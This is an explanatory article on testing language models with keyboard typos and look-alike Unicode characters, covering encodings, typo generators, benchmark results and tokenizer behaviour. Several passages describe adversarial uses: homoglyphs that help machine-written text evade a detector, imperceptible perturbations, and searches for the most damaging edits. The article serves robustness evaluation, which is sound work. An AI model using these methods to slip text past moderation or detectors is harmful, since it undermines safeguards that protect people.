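# Testing language models with look-alike characters and keyboard typos, and how tokenizers distort the result

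## Why small spelling changes are used to test language models

A language model is a program that has learned from a very large body of text to predict, and so write, more text. Evaluators usually measure it on clean questions with known answers. A robustness test repeats the measurement after changing the input in a way that shouldn't change the answer. In one family of these tests, the evaluator changes only the spelling of a few words and records how far accuracy falls. The change may be a keyboard typo, which replaces a letter with one from a neighbouring key. The evaluator can also substitute a homoglyph, a character that looks the same but that computers store differently, such as the Cyrillic а in place of the Latin a.

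The table shows one question without edits and then with each of the two edits, which both change the first "a" in "Canada". The last column lists that word's stored values in hexadecimal, or base 16, which uses A to F as extra digits.

| Version | Text | Changed letter | Stored bytes of the word |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clean | Who is the Prime Minister of Canada? | a (U+0061) | 43 61 6E 61 64 61 |
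| Keyboard typo | Who is the Prime Minister of Csnada? | s (U+0073) | 43 73 6E 61 64 61 |
| Homoglyph | Who is the Prime Minister of Cаnada? | а (U+0430) | 43 D0 B0 6E 61 64 61 |

A person who sees "Csnada" instead of "Canada" in a question pauses briefly and then answers. Readers usually don't notice when a Cyrillic letter replaces its Latin look-alike, because most fonts draw the two identically. Software that compares stored character codes treats both altered spellings as different words from "Canada", so a text editor searching for "Canada" will skip them.

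### From letters to numbers

Unicode, the standard behind nearly all modern text, assigns each character a number called a code point, written as U+ followed by a hexadecimal number. The Unicode Consortium's *Glossary of Unicode Terms* defines a character by its role in written language rather than its shape, so Latin and Cyrillic letters have separate code points even when they look alike. The font determines the glyph, which is the shape shown on the screen.

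Files and networks carry bytes, which are numbers from 0 to 255, so software needs a rule for turning code points into bytes. The usual rule is UTF-8, which 98.3% of websites used in July 2024, according to *Data interference* (Di Cristofaro, 2025). *Character encodings*, an introduction by the web standards body W3C, explains that UTF-8 uses one byte for each ASCII character (unaccented English letters, digits and common punctuation), two for each character of several other alphabets, and three or four for each of the rest. The typo in the table replaces one byte with another, while the homoglyph replaces one byte with two, both with values above 127, which unaccented English letters never use.

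In most language models, a separate program called the tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which may be whole common words, fragments of rare ones or single bytes. The full list of possible tokens is the tokenizer's vocabulary. *TokSuite* (Altıntaş, Ehghaghi and colleagues, 2025) compares fourteen tokenizers with vocabularies ranging from 259 entries to more than 256,000. Each entry has an ID number, which the model uses to look up the token's embedding in a table. The embedding is a long list of numbers whose values are set during training. The rest of the model has access to the text only through these embeddings.

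What a model can learn about a word depends on how the tokenizer splits it. Altıntaş and colleagues give the example of "dogs". If the tokenizer splits it into "dog" and "s", the model can reuse what it has learned about "dog" but must combine the two pieces. If "dogs" is a single entry in the tokenizer's vocabulary, one embedding represents both the animal and the plural.

"Canada" is a common word, so a tokenizer with a large English vocabulary probably has a single entry for it. The tokenizer is very unlikely to have an entry for "Csnada", so it has to combine smaller ones, perhaps "Cs", "n" and "ada", whose embeddings the model learned from other words. Replacing an "a" with the look-alike Cyrillic letter produces a different set of pieces. The ID numbers don't link either set to the entry for "Canada". If the model still answers correctly, it either learned the connection in training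 or inferred the answer from the rest of the question.

### What the tests are for

The simplest reason for these tests is that people mistype. In *Observations on Typing from 136 Million Keystrokes*, Dhakal, Feit and colleagues (2018) had 168,960 volunteers copy fifteen English sentences as quickly and accurately as they could. On average, 1.17% of the characters were still wrong when the volunteers moved on. *How do people type on mobile devices?* (2019), a similar study of 37,370 volunteers using phones, reported a rate of 2.3%. For a 36-character question, like the one about Canada, that means one wrong character in every two or three questions typed on a keyboard and nearly one per question typed on a phone. These figures are a rough guide, because the volunteers were copying sentences rather than composing prompts, and the keyboard volunteers came from a website for people who like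 to test their typing. In a subsample of 783 people, Dhakal and colleagues also found wrong letters (1.65%) more often than missing ones (0.80%) or extra ones (0.67%), which gives some support to using letter replacement as the standard artificial typo.

To represent real users, a test has to imitate their errors, which depend on their language and keyboard. *Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* (2025) generates typos from each language's own keyboard layout. Japanese users mostly type through software that converts keystrokes into Japanese script. *Evaluating the Robustness of Japanese LLMs to IME-Related and Typographical Errors* (2026) argues that typo research has focused mostly on English and has paid little attention to the errors that arise with this software.

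Some misspellings are deliberate. Scammers use them to write text that victims can read but spam filters miss, and *Misspellings in Natural Language Processing* (Sperduti and Moreo, 2025) describes the same trick being used against automatic moderation of hate speech. The best evidence that visual disguise occurs in real phishing comes from Lee, Lee and colleagues (2025), in *BitAbuse*. They collected 262,258 reports that users had posted between 2017 and 2022 on a website about Bitcoin fraud, and extracted 325,580 English sentences. Of these, 26,591, about 8%, contained characters that imitate ordinary letters (homoglyphs), mostly in place of vowels. Homoglyph tests therefore reflect a real practice, although the 8% comes from reported scams, not email in general, and many of the substitutes are accented letters that an attentive reader would notice.

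Lee and colleagues also tested five methods for restoring the original wording, and all five did better on real disguises than on artificial ones. GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, correctly restored 72% of words in the real sentences and 50% in the artificial set. Artificial tests can therefore overstate how well real scammers' disguises work.

Homoglyphs can also help machine-written text evade detectors. *Ontological Instability and Statistical Amplification* (2026) tested them against a detector built on RoBERTa, a language model from 2019. The paper reports that the detector missed 13% of the samples when 5% of the characters were replaced, about 14 per text. At 20% it missed 41%, and heavier replacement added almost nothing. The paper attributes this to homoglyphs turning common tokens into rare or unknown ones. Rare tokens are more likely than unknown ones, since RoBERTa's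 standard tokenizer starts from bytes and can represent any input.

Finally, spelling changes can be used to test how a model represents words. If a model's knowledge about Canada depends on a single token, and the model has learned nothing about the letters inside it, then splitting the token should make the model lose that knowledge. If training has also taught the model how fragments spell words, the loss should be small. The edit doesn't have to be one that anyone would type, and a bizarre edit may even be better because the model is less likely to have seen it before. Unrealistic edits are unsuitable for estimating how a model performs for ordinary users, however, and a product team would learn almost nothing about its customers from a test that corrupts every fifth character.

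### Why evaluators pair typos with homoglyphs

A typo loses a letter of the original text and sometimes produces another real word ("car" for "cat"), so part of any drop in a model's score may come from questions that have become harder for people too. A homoglyph looks like the letter it replaces, so human readers should do as well on the homoglyph version as on the clean one. Any drop in a model's score on the homoglyph version therefore comes from how software encodes and splits the text.

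Models are more familiar with typos than with look-alike characters because they train on web text, which is full of typos. Altıntaş and colleagues point out that a tokenizer built from web text may include the misspelling "teh" as a single token, in which case the model has an embedding for it and plenty of examples to learn from. Cyrillic а is common in Russian and related languages, but it rarely appears alone in the middle of an English word. Di Cristofaro describes homoglyphs as widespread on social media, where people use look-alike characters from distant parts of Unicode as a substitute for typefaces, so the training data of a model trained on the open web probably includes some of them.

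If a model's performance drops only a little with typos but a lot with homoglyphs, the model has probably learned common misspellings from seeing them, not a grasp of spelling that carries over to unfamiliar characters. Large drops on both suggest that it depends on intact tokens. Both inferences are uncertain because the two edits differ in more than familiarity. The homoglyph also adds a byte and may break the word into more tokens than the typo does.

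### The tests before 2022

Research on misspelling is much older than language models, but for decades it was about correcting errors. Sperduti and Moreo date the shift away from this to around 2010, when text by ordinary users became common on the web, and they credit a few papers from 2018 and 2019 with reviving interest in how misspellings affect neural networks. The systems in those papers are obsolete, so their scores don't describe current models, but the methods are still used and some of the puzzles remain unsolved.

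The best-known study of these spelling changes is *Synthetic and Natural Noise Both Break Neural Machine Translation* (Belinkov and Bisk, 2017). Belinkov and Bisk corrupted transcripts of French, German and Czech TED talks in several ways, then ran them through systems that translated them into English. For the keyboard typo, they replaced one letter in every word with an adjacent key, so that "noise" became "noide". They scored the output with BLEU, which measures overlap with a human translation on a scale from 0 to 100. On German, a system that used subword tokens fell from 34.22 to 0.61. A German speaker had no trouble translating a sentence with scrambled letters that the systems failed to translate.

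Changing one letter in every word introduces errors at many times the rate of real typists. But Belinkov and Bisk also tested human errors collected from Wikipedia edits and learners' essays, inserting one wherever their lists included an error for that word. This changed only about 40% of the German words, and the same system's BLEU score still dropped to 10.68.

Systems without a subword tokenizer can also fail. One that read German character by character fell from 29.97 to 2.96, which is nearly as bad as the systems that used subwords. Training also mattered a great deal. A simple French system scored 4.27 on keyboard typos after training on clean text and 29.75 after training on text with such typos. But training on typos barely improved its score on natural errors, from 12.58 to 13.16.

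Moradi and Samwald (2021), in *Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Language Models to Input Perturbations*, applied the method to the general-purpose language models BERT, RoBERTa, XLNet and ELMo. They argued that hostile, optimised edits represent a worst case, and that evaluators also need to know how models handle ordinary noise. So they kept their edits mild ("Who is the Prime Monister of Canada?") and ran a user study to check that people could still understand the altered text. Replacing characters with ones from adjacent keys lowered BERT's score at sorting questions by type from 90.4 to 76.1.

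ELMo, which builds each word's representation from its characters, started lower, at 84.8, and fell to 74.7. It lost fewer points than BERT under this edit in all five tasks that Moradi and Samwald tried. Reading characters may have helped, but ELMo also differed from BERT in size, architecture and training, and the experiment can't separate these possible causes.

The use of homoglyphs to test language models comes from computer security. In July 2000, scammers used the address paypaI.com, with a capital I in place of the final l, to collect PayPal passwords. Boucher, Shumailov and colleagues recount this case in *Bad Characters* (2021), where they applied the same trick to language software. They called four kinds of edit "imperceptible perturbations": homoglyphs, invisible characters, control codes that reorder text on the screen, and control codes that delete it. When they typed "paypal"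 with one Cyrillic а into Google Translate, the Russian output was "папа", meaning father. In their main experiments, they searched for the most damaging edits and found that one could significantly reduce a vulnerable system's performance, while three functionally broke most of the systems. A determined attacker would choose edits this way, so homoglyphs scattered at random, as in most later robustness tests, should do less harm per character.

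### The tokenizer's share of the drop

A drop in score on any of these tests reflects both the model and its tokenizer. With a different tokenizer, the same model design will receive the same edited word as different pieces. In *When Is Noise Response Universal?*, Tao, Friedland and Kong (2026) compared the effects of changing individual letters and dropping whole words. At equal rates, changing letters disturbed the token sequence four to ten times as much as dropping words, because a dropped word leaves its neighbours intact while a changed letter forces the tokenizer to split the word again.

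The models' reactions fit that explanation. Removing words changed the outputs of 18 language models by similar amounts, with a spread of 2.0% around the average, while changing letters produced a spread of 4.8%. The gap was wider among nine models that turn sentences into embeddings for tasks such as search, with spreads of 2.2% for removing words and 14.2% for changing letters. Tao and colleagues don't attribute the whole effect to the tokenizer, though. When they compared edits that disturbed the tokens equally, removing a meaningful word still altered a model's representation of the sentence more than respelling one did.

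Comparing released models doesn't show whether the tokenizer is responsible for a difference in performance. Qwen 3 and Llama 3 have different tokenizers, but as Altıntaş and colleagues note, they also differ in training data, length of training and architecture, any of which could explain why one handles a Cyrillic letter better. Developers also reuse tokenizers, which makes the cause harder to identify. Meta's OPT models use GPT-2's tokenizer, and the Pythia and MPT-7B-8k models use the one built for GPT-NeoX-20B, so a single tokenizer's weakness can appear in several families of models and be mistaken for a property of each.

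## How to make homoglyph and typo tests

To separate the tokenizer's share of a drop in score from the model's, an evaluator needs to know exactly which characters changed. The perturbation rate, the share of characters or words that a test changes, doesn't show this. Two tests with a stated rate of 10% can differ several-fold in how many letters they alter, depending on what the evaluator counts, which letters have a look-alike and which parts of the prompt must stay unchanged.

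### Finding look-alike characters

The official list of homoglyphs is confusables.txt, a data file in the Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Security Mechanisms* (2026), or Unicode Technical Standard #39. The standard helps software detect spoofed names, such as a web address with one Cyrillic letter in it. The file lists characters that people could mistake for others and gives each one a "prototype", the character or characters it resembles. For example, the entry for the Cyrillic с begins "0441 ; 0063", which means that U+0441 has the Latin c (U+0063) as its prototype. The prototype of œ is the two letters "oe". In *confusables.txt and NFKC disagree on 31 characters*, the blogger paultendo counts about 6,565 characters in the file.

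Under the standard, two pieces of text are confusable if they have the same "skeleton". To compute a skeleton, a program first applies NFD, a form of Unicode normalization that splits accented letters into a base letter and a separate accent. It then removes characters that are normally invisible, replaces each remaining character with its prototype, and applies NFD again in case the replacements introduced accented letters. If the text contains Hebrew or Arabic, the program puts the characters in the order they appear on screen before these steps.

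"Cаnada" with a Cyrillic а has the skeleton "Canada", so it is confusable with the ordinary spelling. "Cánada" isn't, because none of the steps removes the accent. Many of the substitutes in the phishing messages that Lee and colleagues collected were accented letters, so a test that follows the standard strictly will leave out substitutes that scammers use.

Skeletons are only good for comparing texts. The digit 1 has the lowercase letter l as its prototype, so an evaluator who tried to clean a maths problem by replacing it with its skeleton would turn every 1 into an l. The Unicode Consortium warns against using skeletons to normalize text.

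To make a test, the evaluator searches the file for characters whose prototype is a given Latin letter. For c, these include the Cyrillic с, the Greek ϲ and the Coptic ⲥ. The resulting list is too broad for a test that depends on people not noticing the swap. The Unicode Consortium gathered candidates from volunteers and from programs that searched fonts for identical glyphs, then removed a pair only if the two characters always looked different at common sizes, so a pair that matches in just one common font could remain. The Consortium also made the data transitive, so if X resembles Y and Y resembles Z, then X counts as resembling Z. This is why the dotless ı counts as a match for i, which it resembles only when both have an accent on top.

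A smaller file, intentional.txt, is a better starting point. It contains pairs that a typeface designer would probably draw identically on purpose. Even these pairs are worth checking in the font that people will see, because similarity depends on the typeface and sometimes on the style. For example, the Cyrillic т looks like an m in some cursive fonts, according to a software library's readme on raku.land. The font doesn't affect a language model that receives text, but the test assumes that a person could easily read the altered question, and that depends on the font.

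### Styled letters and invisible characters

Evaluators sometimes use "homoglyph" for characters that software treats differently from a Cyrillic а. The table compares four characters that could disguise the letter a. Its last column shows how each is changed by NFKC, a stronger form of normalization that replaces typographic variants with ordinary characters.

| Kind of character | Example | Code point | Effect of NFKC |
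|---|---|---|---|
| Look-alike from another script | Cyrillic а | U+0430 | None |
| Fullwidth letter | ａ | U+FF41 | Becomes a |
| Styled letter | 𝖺 (mathematical sans-serif) | U+1D5BA | Becomes a |
| Invisible character | Zero-width non-joiner, next to an ordinary a | U+200C | None |

Some tokenizers apply NFKC before splitting the text, so the model receives the same input for the fullwidth version of a question as for the clean one and can't lose any accuracy. If a test mixes fullwidth and Cyrillic letters, the average will understate the harm from the Cyrillic letters for that model. paultendo counted 31 characters that NFKC and the confusables file map differently. One is the old-fashioned long s (ſ), which NFKC converts to s but the confusables file maps to f.

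Unicode's script labels help to sort the candidates. In the Unicode Consortium's examples, a version of "Circle" with three Cyrillic letters and three Latin ones fails the standard's single-script test, but a version entirely in mathematical letters passes because Unicode treats those letters as common to all scripts. "Scope" also passes when every letter is Cyrillic ("ѕсоре"), so a homoglyph test that replaces many letters can turn an English word into one that software identifies as Russian.

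Invisible characters need a separate test because they add to the text instead of replacing letters. In some languages, they can also change a word's meaning. In Persian, the spellings of "names of" and "a letter" differ only by a zero-width non-joiner.

### Letters without a good look-alike

Many evaluators will take a ready-made map from a software library, and these vary in quality. OpenAttack, a library for attacking text classifiers, has one with 38 entries for the lowercase letters, the digits, the hyphen and the apostrophe. It replaces e with the Cyrillic е, which is a near-perfect match, but it also replaces n with the Armenian ո, t with the typewriter-style 𝚝 and x with the multiplication sign ×. NFKC would turn the 𝚝 back into a plain t. The map replaces the digits 1 and 0 with the letters l and O, so "10" becomes "lO". It has no entries for capitals, and it maps m to itself.

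The program picks a random position in a word and looks up the character there. If the map has no entry for that character, the program leaves the word unchanged and doesn't try another position. In "Canada", one attempt in six lands on the capital C, which isn't in the map, and changes nothing. The achieved rate is therefore lower than the nominal rate, which is the rate the evaluator asked for.

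A stricter map widens the gap between the nominal and achieved rates. If an evaluator accepts only Cyrillic letters that look right in nearly every font, the lowercase map covers roughly a, c, e, i, j, o, p, s, x and y. These make up about half the letters in ordinary English, so a nominal rate of 10% of letters yields about 5%. A strict map is fine as long as the evaluator reports the achieved rate (characters changed divided by total characters) and uses it when comparing homoglyphs with typos. Typos rarely have this problem because every letter has a neighbour on the keyboard.

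### Making typos

A typo generator needs an adjacency map, which lists the neighbours of each key. On an English keyboard, the entry for s could list only a and d, from the same row, or also w, e, z and x, from the rows above and below. The entries differ between layouts. On a German keyboard, the key to the right of t is z, not y.

Besides substitution, which replaces a letter, most generators offer three other operations. The table applies each of them to the word "keyboard".

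| Operation | Result | Change |
|---|---|---|
| Substitution | keyboatd | t replaces its neighbour r |
| Insertion | keyboasrd | An extra s follows the a |
| Deletion | keyoard | The b is missing |
| Transposition | keybaord | o and a trade places |

Substitution typos are the natural comparison for a homoglyph test, because both replace one character and keep the word the same length. A test of how well a model handles real typing should use all four kinds of typo.

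The simplest generator picks any letter with equal probability and replaces it with any other letter. This is easy to describe and works for every alphabet, but the results don't look much like real typos. Most letters have two neighbours in their row, so a random replacement picks one of them only 2 times in 25. Random generators also change first letters as often as any others, although real typists seldom get them wrong. TextAttack, a library for testing language software, has options to leave a word's first or last letter unchanged.

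*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* goes further with a generator named MulTypo, which covers twelve languages and takes their layouts from a database of Windows keyboards. It works as follows:

1. It multiplies the number of words by the chosen rate and rounds the result to get the number of typos.
2. It picks a word at random, with a probability proportional to the square root of the word's length. In "What is the capital of Canada?", "capital" is nearly twice as likely as "is". If the word has only one character or contains a number, in digits or in words, it picks another.
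3. It picks a position in the word. The first letter has a weight of 0, the second 0.1 and the last 0.2, and the weights of the letters in between rise evenly.
4. It picks an operation. Insertion has a probability of 15.25%, and the other three have 28.25% each.
5. It makes the edit. New letters come from the keys immediately to the left or right in the same row, and two letters can trade places only if a trained typist would use different hands for them. If the edit changes nothing or reverses an earlier typo, the generator tries a different operation on the same word.
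6. It halves the word's weight, so that the next typo will probably fall elsewhere, and returns to step 2 until it has made enough typos or run out of attempts.

A transposition can swap the last letter of a word with the space after it, as when the German "der Teile" becomes "de rTeile" in one of the paper's examples.

Several of these rules rest on earlier typing research, whose findings differ on some points. In the keystroke study by Dhakal and colleagues, wrong letters were about twice as common as missing ones, but MulTypo makes the two equally likely. MulTypo also ignores slips to the row above or below and imitates only physical keyboards. People make different slips on phones, and autocorrect turns some of them into other words.

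*Evaluating Robustness of Large Language Models Against Multilingual Typographical Errors* tested whether the rules make typos more realistic by comparing MulTypo with a baseline that applies the same four operations without regard to the keyboard. At least 15 people per language judged whether the typos seemed natural in 30 sentences, half from each generator. In English, they accepted an average of 10.0 out of 15 sentences from MulTypo and 4.8 out of 15 from the baseline. MulTypo did significantly better in every language except Arabic, where the baseline was slightly ahead.

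This evidence is weaker than it looks, because the instructions described natural typos as ones people might realistically make on a physical keyboard and gave adjacent-key errors as an example. People who follow that advice will prefer MulTypo because it uses adjacent keys, whether or not its typos are realistic in other ways. In Armenian and Georgian, more than half the participants also had only a basic command of the language. Still, people clearly found the baseline's typos odder, and Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, scored lower with them than with MulTypo's in 13 of 15 comparisons. A keyboard-aware generator is therefore the better choice for estimating the effect of ordinary typing errors. Random replacement is often enough for studying tokenizers, and it has fewer settings to explain.

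### Choosing the rate, the scope and the protected text

A 10% edit rate per character changes far more words than a 10% rate per word. If each letter has an independent 10% chance of changing, a five-letter word has a 41% chance of at least one edit (1 − 0.9⁵), and a ten-letter word has a 65% chance. At a rate of 10% per word, one word in ten changes, regardless of length. Rates per character are easier to compare with measurements of human typing, which usually count characters. Rates per word are a better guide to how much of the text the tokenizer will split differently, because a single edit often breaks up a word.

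English words average about six characters, including the space, so MulTypo's rate of 10% of words comes to about 1.7% of characters. That falls between the error rates that the two copying studies measured on keyboards (1.17%) and on phones (2.3%). MulTypo's higher settings, 40% and 70% of words, are stress tests.

Next, the evaluator has to decide which parts of the prompt to edit. A prompt usually contains instructions and a question, and often a few solved examples. Real users make mistakes in all of their own text, which is a reason to edit everything they would type. But in many products a developer writes the instructions and checks them carefully. Typos in the instructions can also distort the score. If a typo damages "Answer with A, B, C or D", the model may write out its answer as a sentence, and an automatic grader that expects a letter will mark it wrong, so the drop in score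 partly reflects the format of the reply. The MulTypo experiments put typos only into the benchmark's own material and left the task instructions clean.

Some words in the question may also need protection. A single wrong digit changes the answer to an arithmetic problem, and one slip on an English keyboard can turn "nine" into "mine". In program code, using a Cyrillic look-alike in one mention of a variable creates a second variable, which may break the program. Names are harder to decide on. A typo can turn one person's name into another's, but users often misspell names, so a test that protects every name will miss a common problem.

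Rules that protect words from edits can also cover more words than the evaluator intended. MulTypo skips any word that contains an entry from its list of number expressions, so if the English list includes "one", it also skips "phone" and "money". The evaluator should count the eligible words after applying such rules and state whether the edit rate refers to those words or to the whole text.

### Random edits or the worst ones

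The evaluator can place the edits at random or, like an attacker, search for the most damaging ones. OpenAttack uses a simple search. It replaces each word in turn with a placeholder for an unknown word and records the classifier's confidence in its original answer. Starting with the words whose replacement lowered confidence most, it changes one random character in each of up to five words (the default limit) and checks whether the classifier's answer has changed. TextAttack offers a more thorough search that uses homoglyphs and invisible characters, based on the method in *Bad Characters*.

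Searching for the most harmful edits suits security work, but it makes models harder to compare. The worst edits for one model may be harmless for another, so each model ends up with different questions, and the search can try more edits on a model that allows more queries. Random edits avoid both problems because the evaluator can make them once, save the text and give every model the same file.

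When edits are random, the result for a short question depends heavily on whether the one typo happens to fall on "of" or on "capital". The evaluator should therefore repeat the process with several random seeds (the starting numbers that determine a program's random choices) and report the average and the spread between seeds. Anyone repeating the test will also need the map and the software versions, because the Unicode Consortium doesn't guarantee that a character's prototype will stay the same between versions of the data.

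### The choices in reWordBench

*reWordBench* (Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues, 2025) tests reward models with both kinds of edit. A reward model scores another model's answers, and developers use the scores to train that model. Each test item comes from an existing benchmark, RewardBench, and has a prompt, a better response and a worse one. The reward model succeeds if it scores the better response higher.

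Wu and colleagues edited both the prompt and the response, since a reward model reads both. For typos, they either replaced one character in 30% of the words or swapped two adjacent characters in 50%. They ran the replacement test once with neighbouring keys and once with any letter. They took their homoglyphs from TextAttack, reasoning that such characters can occur when software reads text from scanned images. They left maths and code out of both the typo and homoglyph tests. They chose edits at random, and said they would expect a search for the most damaging edits to cause larger drops.

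One of the strongest models in the test, Skywork-Critic-Llama-3.1-70B, ranked 92% of the clean pairs correctly. It got 89% right when typos used random letters and 90% when they used neighbouring keys, so the choice of adjacency map hardly mattered. Homoglyphs reduced its score to 59%, not far above the 50% expected from guessing.

A fair comparison of homoglyphs and typos needs the same number of edits, ideally in the same positions. Wu and colleagues give a rate for the typos but none for the homoglyphs. Homoglyphs may well be far more damaging than typos, but if the homoglyph test changed many more letters, part of the gap between the results comes from the number of edits.

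### A worked example

"What is the capital of Canada?" has 30 characters: 24 letters, five spaces and a question mark. Suppose the evaluator sets a rate of 0.10 per character, so each eligible position has an independent 10% chance of changing. The homoglyph test uses the strict Cyrillic map described above, plus a Cyrillic С for the capital C. In the typo test, every letter is eligible. Positions in the table count from the W, including spaces.

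| Edit | Eligible positions | Number eligible | Expected edits | Achieved rate | Chance of no edit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Homoglyph | 3, 6, 7, 11, 13–16, 18, 21, 24, 25, 27, 29 | 14 | 1.4 | 4.7% | 0.9¹⁴ = 23% |
| Keyboard typo | 1–4, 6, 7, 9–11, 13–19, 21, 22, 24–29 | 24 | 2.4 | 8.0% | 0.9²⁴ = 8% |

Nearly a quarter of homoglyph versions would be identical to the clean question, compared with one in twelve typo versions. If having at least one edit of either kind lowers a model's accuracy on a question by 10 points on average, a test made up of questions like this one would show a drop of 7.7 points for homoglyphs and 9.2 for typos. The model would seem better at handling homoglyphs only because fewer of the homoglyph versions contained an edit. In long questions, the chance of no edit is close to zero, but the number of edits still differs between the two tests.

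One remedy is to leave unchanged items out of the score, as Wu and colleagues did. The clean score then has to cover the same items, and the homoglyph and typo tests may end up with different sets of questions. For short questions, it is better to fix the number of edits. The evaluator picks three of the 14 positions that work for both tests, then puts homoglyphs there in one copy and typos in the other, so each copy has exactly three edits (10%). Because the typos never fall on letters like t and n, this design is good for comparing the two kinds of edit but poor for estimating how real typos affect users.

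MulTypo would make only one typo in the same question. The question has six words, and 10% of six is 0.6, which rounds to one. So a stated rate of "10%" can mean one edit or three.

### Checking the edited questions

Before running any model, the evaluator should check whether people can still answer the edited questions. For homoglyphs, a program can do part of this check by comparing the skeletons of the original and edited versions. If the skeletons differ, an edit has introduced a character that isn't a listed look-alike. If they match, someone still has to look at a sample in a normal font, because some listed pairs look alike only in certain fonts.

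Typo tests need human readers to check that the edited text is still understandable. In the MulTypo study, people judged whether typos looked natural, which doesn't show whether they could understand the sentence. A more direct check is to give people a sample of questions at the highest typo rate in the test, with each person seeing either the clean or the edited version of a question, and compare accuracy on the two versions. If people do noticeably worse on the edited version, the evaluator should lower the typo rate or subtract the human loss in accuracy from the model's.

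The evaluator also has to check that the edits haven't changed the correct answer. In one example from Wu and colleagues, a request to name two animals "that live in the ocean" becomes "that live on the pcean". Most people would still think of fish and dolphins, but "on" is a real word, and in a geography question the same slip could change the answer. Comparing the edited words with a dictionary will catch typos that form real words. Removing every question that contains one would make the test too easy, since real typists make these mistakes too and spell-checkers often miss them. It is better to have a person read the flagged questions and remove only those whose answer has changed.

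Automatic measures of meaning are less useful here. Wu and colleagues required a minimum similarity score from a separate language model when they translated text back and forth or deleted words, but not when they edited characters. Such a score would be hard to trust for homoglyphs, because the model that produces it may handle a Cyrillic letter as badly as the model under test does.

Homoglyphs can also change the correct answer if a question is about spelling. If one a in "Canada" becomes Cyrillic, a person will still count three a's, but a program that counts Latin a's will find two, so a model that answers "two" isn't obviously wrong. Questions about letters, character counts or exact strings don't belong in a homoglyph test unless the evaluator has decided in advance which answer to accept.

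## What a tokenizer does to a changed word

The tokenizer processes the edited questions before they reach the model. Hugging Face's *Tokenizer*, the documentation for a widely used software library, describes the main steps: a normalizer rewrites some characters, a pre-tokenizer cuts the text into words, and a segmentation algorithm splits each word into tokens from the vocabulary. A tokenizer also needs a rule for characters missing from its vocabulary, which rarely matters for typos but matters a great deal for look-alike characters. Depending on the tokenizer, the word "cat" with a Cyrillic а can become one, three or four tokens.

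### Normalization

Unicode can often store the same text in several ways. The letter é can be one character (U+00E9) or a plain e followed by a combining accent (U+0065 U+0301), and software that compares bytes treats the two as different. The Unicode Consortium's *Unicode Normalization Forms* (2026) defines four standard rewritings that remove such differences, of which NFC and NFKC matter most here.

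NFC converts sequences that represent the same character, and should always look the same, to a single form. It breaks each character into its parts, puts the accents in a fixed order, and rejoins the parts wherever Unicode has a combined character. NFKC does the same but breaks characters down further, so it also replaces variants that may look different, such as fullwidth letters, ligatures and superscripts.

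| Input | After NFC | After NFKC |
|---|---|---|
| e + combining accent | é | é |
| Kelvin sign (U+212A), which looks like K | K | K |
| Fullwidth ａ (U+FF41) | Unchanged | a |
| 2⁵ | Unchanged | 25 |
| Cyrillic а (U+0430) | Unchanged | Unchanged |
| The typo "cst" | Unchanged | Unchanged |

Both normalization forms take their replacements from a list of decompositions in Unicode's character data. The Cyrillic а has no decomposition because Unicode treats it as a separate letter from the Latin a, so it survives normalization. Typos also survive, since no normalization form changes ASCII text. The Kelvin sign makes a poor homoglyph for K because even NFC turns it into an ordinary K.

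Many tokenizers skip this step. Of the fourteen that Altıntaş and colleagues compare, ten apply no Unicode normalization, including those of GPT-4o and Llama 3.2. Qwen 3's tokenizer is one of two that apply NFC, and only XGLM's applies NFKC. Tokenizers that apply NFKC usually get it from SentencePiece, a tokenizer library from Google. In *SentencePiece*, Kudo and Richardson (2018) explain that the library applies most of NFKC by default but lets developers substitute their own rules, which it stores in the model file. An evaluator can test whether a tokenizer converts fullwidth letters by checking whether "cat" and the fullwidth "ｃａｔ" produce the same ID numbers.

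Developers have good reasons to avoid NFKC. It turns 2⁵ into 25, and the Unicode Consortium warns against applying it blindly to arbitrary text. *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025), which describes a family of multilingual models, cites the handling of superscripts and ligatures as a big concern, and the models' tokenizer uses NFC instead. A custom SentencePiece rule could also turn every Cyrillic а into a Latin one, which would remove this homoglyph but put a Latin letter into a large share of Russian words.

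Hugging Face's *Components* lists a normalizer for BERT that can convert text to lowercase and strip accents. With both options on, "Cánada" becomes "canada", so the accents common in real phishing messages would have no effect on the model.

### Cutting the text into words

The pre-tokenizer sets boundaries that no token can cross. Editing a word can therefore change only that word's tokens, unless the edit also moves a boundary. Some pre-tokenizers split only at spaces, while GPT-2's also splits wherever letters, digits and punctuation meet. GPT-2's tokenizer keeps each space with the word that follows, so "cat" has one ID at the start of a text and a different one after a space.

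Under GPT-2's rules, whether a changed word stays whole depends on the type of the new character. A Cyrillic а counts as a letter, so "cаt" remains a single unit. The semicolon is next to the l on an English keyboard, and the typo "he;p" becomes three units, "he", ";" and "p". At the same perturbation rate, an adjacency map that includes punctuation keys will therefore break more words than one limited to letters. An invisible zero-width non-joiner also breaks a word, because Unicode doesn't class it as a letter. MulTypo's typos sometimes swap a letter with a space, which alters two words at once.

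SentencePiece can work without first splitting text into words, because it treats a space as an ordinary symbol. If a developer lets it learn tokens that span several words, a typo in one word can also break up a token that contains part of the next word.

### Segmenting "cat" by hand

Most current tokenizers use byte-pair encoding, or BPE. In the byte-level version, the vocabulary starts with the 256 possible bytes. A training program finds the pair of neighbouring pieces that occurs most often in a large body of text, adds the joined pair to the vocabulary, and repeats this thousands of times. GPT-2's 50,257 entries consist of the 256 bytes, 50,000 of these merges and one special marker. To tokenize a new word, the program splits it into bytes and applies the merges in the order it learned them.

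Suppose a tiny tokenizer has only two merges: c + a makes "ca", and then ca + t makes "cat".

1. "cat" starts as c, a, t. The c + a merge produces ca, t, and the ca + t merge produces cat, a single token.
2. "cst" starts as c, s, t. Neither merge applies, so the word remains three tokens.
3. "cаt" with a Cyrillic а starts as c, D0, B0, t, because UTF-8 stores that letter as the bytes D0 and B0. Neither merge applies, so the word becomes four tokens, two of which are halves of a letter.

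If the tokenizer also had a merge for D0 + B0, the Cyrillic а would be a single token and the word would have three. Real tokenizers trained on some Russian text probably have this merge, since а is one of the most common Russian letters. They are less likely to have every merge for the Coptic ⲥ, which takes three bytes, or the mathematical 𝖺, which takes four. A homoglyph test that uses rare scripts can therefore create more tokens per edit than one that uses only Cyrillic. The blog post *gptf 8 a tokenizer based character encoding* (2025) gives an example from ordinary punctuation, a curly quotation mark that took two tokens in GPT-2's tokenizer but has its own token in GPT-4o's.

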